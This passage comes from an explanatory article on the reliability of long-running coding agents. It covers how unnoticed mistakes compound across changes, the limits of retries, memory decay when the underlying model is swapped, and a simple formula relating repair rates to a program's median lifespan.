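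Mistakes also make later work harder. The table gives the share of changes that succeeded, according to how many earlier changes were still faulty.

| Model | None faulty | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 94% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 78% | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 84% | 76% | 67% |

Part of this decline is because difficult changes tend to cluster. Cuadron and Gupta therefore tried the same changes on the original developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower than on the code with an unnoticed mistake.

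When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Telling them that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the code raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%. An abandoned agent has nobody to tell it about a failure, though an automatic test could do so for faults that the test's author foresaw.

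Retrying helps less than one might expect. Each agent attempted every sequence eight times, and on average at least one attempt succeeded for 71% of the sequences. If every attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, that figure would be 99.7%. Some sequences were too hard for a given model, so an agent that fails to repair a fault once may well fail again.

Other studies find that agents do worse when they continue from their own work. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, a small model, did better on separate tasks in one project than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did when they had to build on earlier results. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that 20 models from eight companies struggled to avoid breaking code that had worked. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) concludes that tests on human-written code overstate what agents can sustain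 on their own.

Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that unnoticed mistakes are the main reason. When they checked that the earlier code was correct, agents did almost as well on their own code as on code written by people, with a gap of less than four percentage points for every model.

Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that rewrites its own tools can get worse at things it used to do well. This damage would build up slowly in an agent that changes its code only when something breaks. At 1.2 repairs a year, such an agent would take nearly 17 years to make 20 changes, while one that rewrites its tools every day could make 20 in under three weeks.

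An agent's memory can decay even if its code stays the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions. Systems that repeatedly summarised their notes tended to lose exact details, and replacing the model that maintained the summaries also lost facts they had previously kept. An agent that switches models because its current one is being retired could therefore forget when its domain name expires. Switching models had almost no effect on systems in which the agent searched its memory for relevant records, and a date in an ordinary calendar file would be safer still.

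None of these experiments ran for months in real time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that existing tests usually last minutes and asks how researchers should define survival for an agent that runs for days.

### How much repair adds to a program's life

The survival formula for a program with several dependencies can include repairs. Suppose faults that an agent could repair arrive at 1.2 a year, and faults that it can't repair arrive at 0.3 a year. These rates are illustrative; together they make up the 1.5 a year used earlier for a bot like Sample's. If the agent fixes a share r of the repairable faults, then

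median life = 0.693 / (1.2 × (1 − r) + 0.3)

| Share of repairable faults fixed | Stopping rate per year | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 5.5 months |
| 50% | 0.90 | 9 months |
| 90% | 0.42 | 20 months |
| All | 0.30 | 2.3 years |

Fixing the last tenth of the repairable faults adds about eight months to the median, more than twice as much as fixing the first half. Even an agent that fixes every repairable fault reaches a median of only 2.3 years, because unrepairable faults still occur. If the agent fixes 90% of the repairable faults and its owner halves the rate of unrepairable ones, perhaps by prepaying for the host and choosing services that need no account, the median rises to about 2.6 years.

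The share r is lower than the success rates in most tests, because a repair has to go right in several ways. The agent has to notice the fault, fix it, and leave a fix that lasts. If each has an 80% chance, r is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

and the median life is a little over nine months. To fix 90% of the faults, the agent would need about a 97% chance at each of the three.

The formula also assumes that the repairer itself costs nothing and never fails. A real agent needs a model and money for inference, which a plain script doesn't. If these needs add faults at a rate a that the agent can't repair, it lasts longer than the script only if

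1.2 × r > a

Suppose the agent fixes 90% of the repairable faults but its own needs add 0.5 faults a year. Its median life is then nine months instead of 20. If its needs added 1.08 faults a year, the agent would last no longer than the script. An agent with no income also stops when its money runs out, however good it is at repairs, and that date can matter more than any of these rates.
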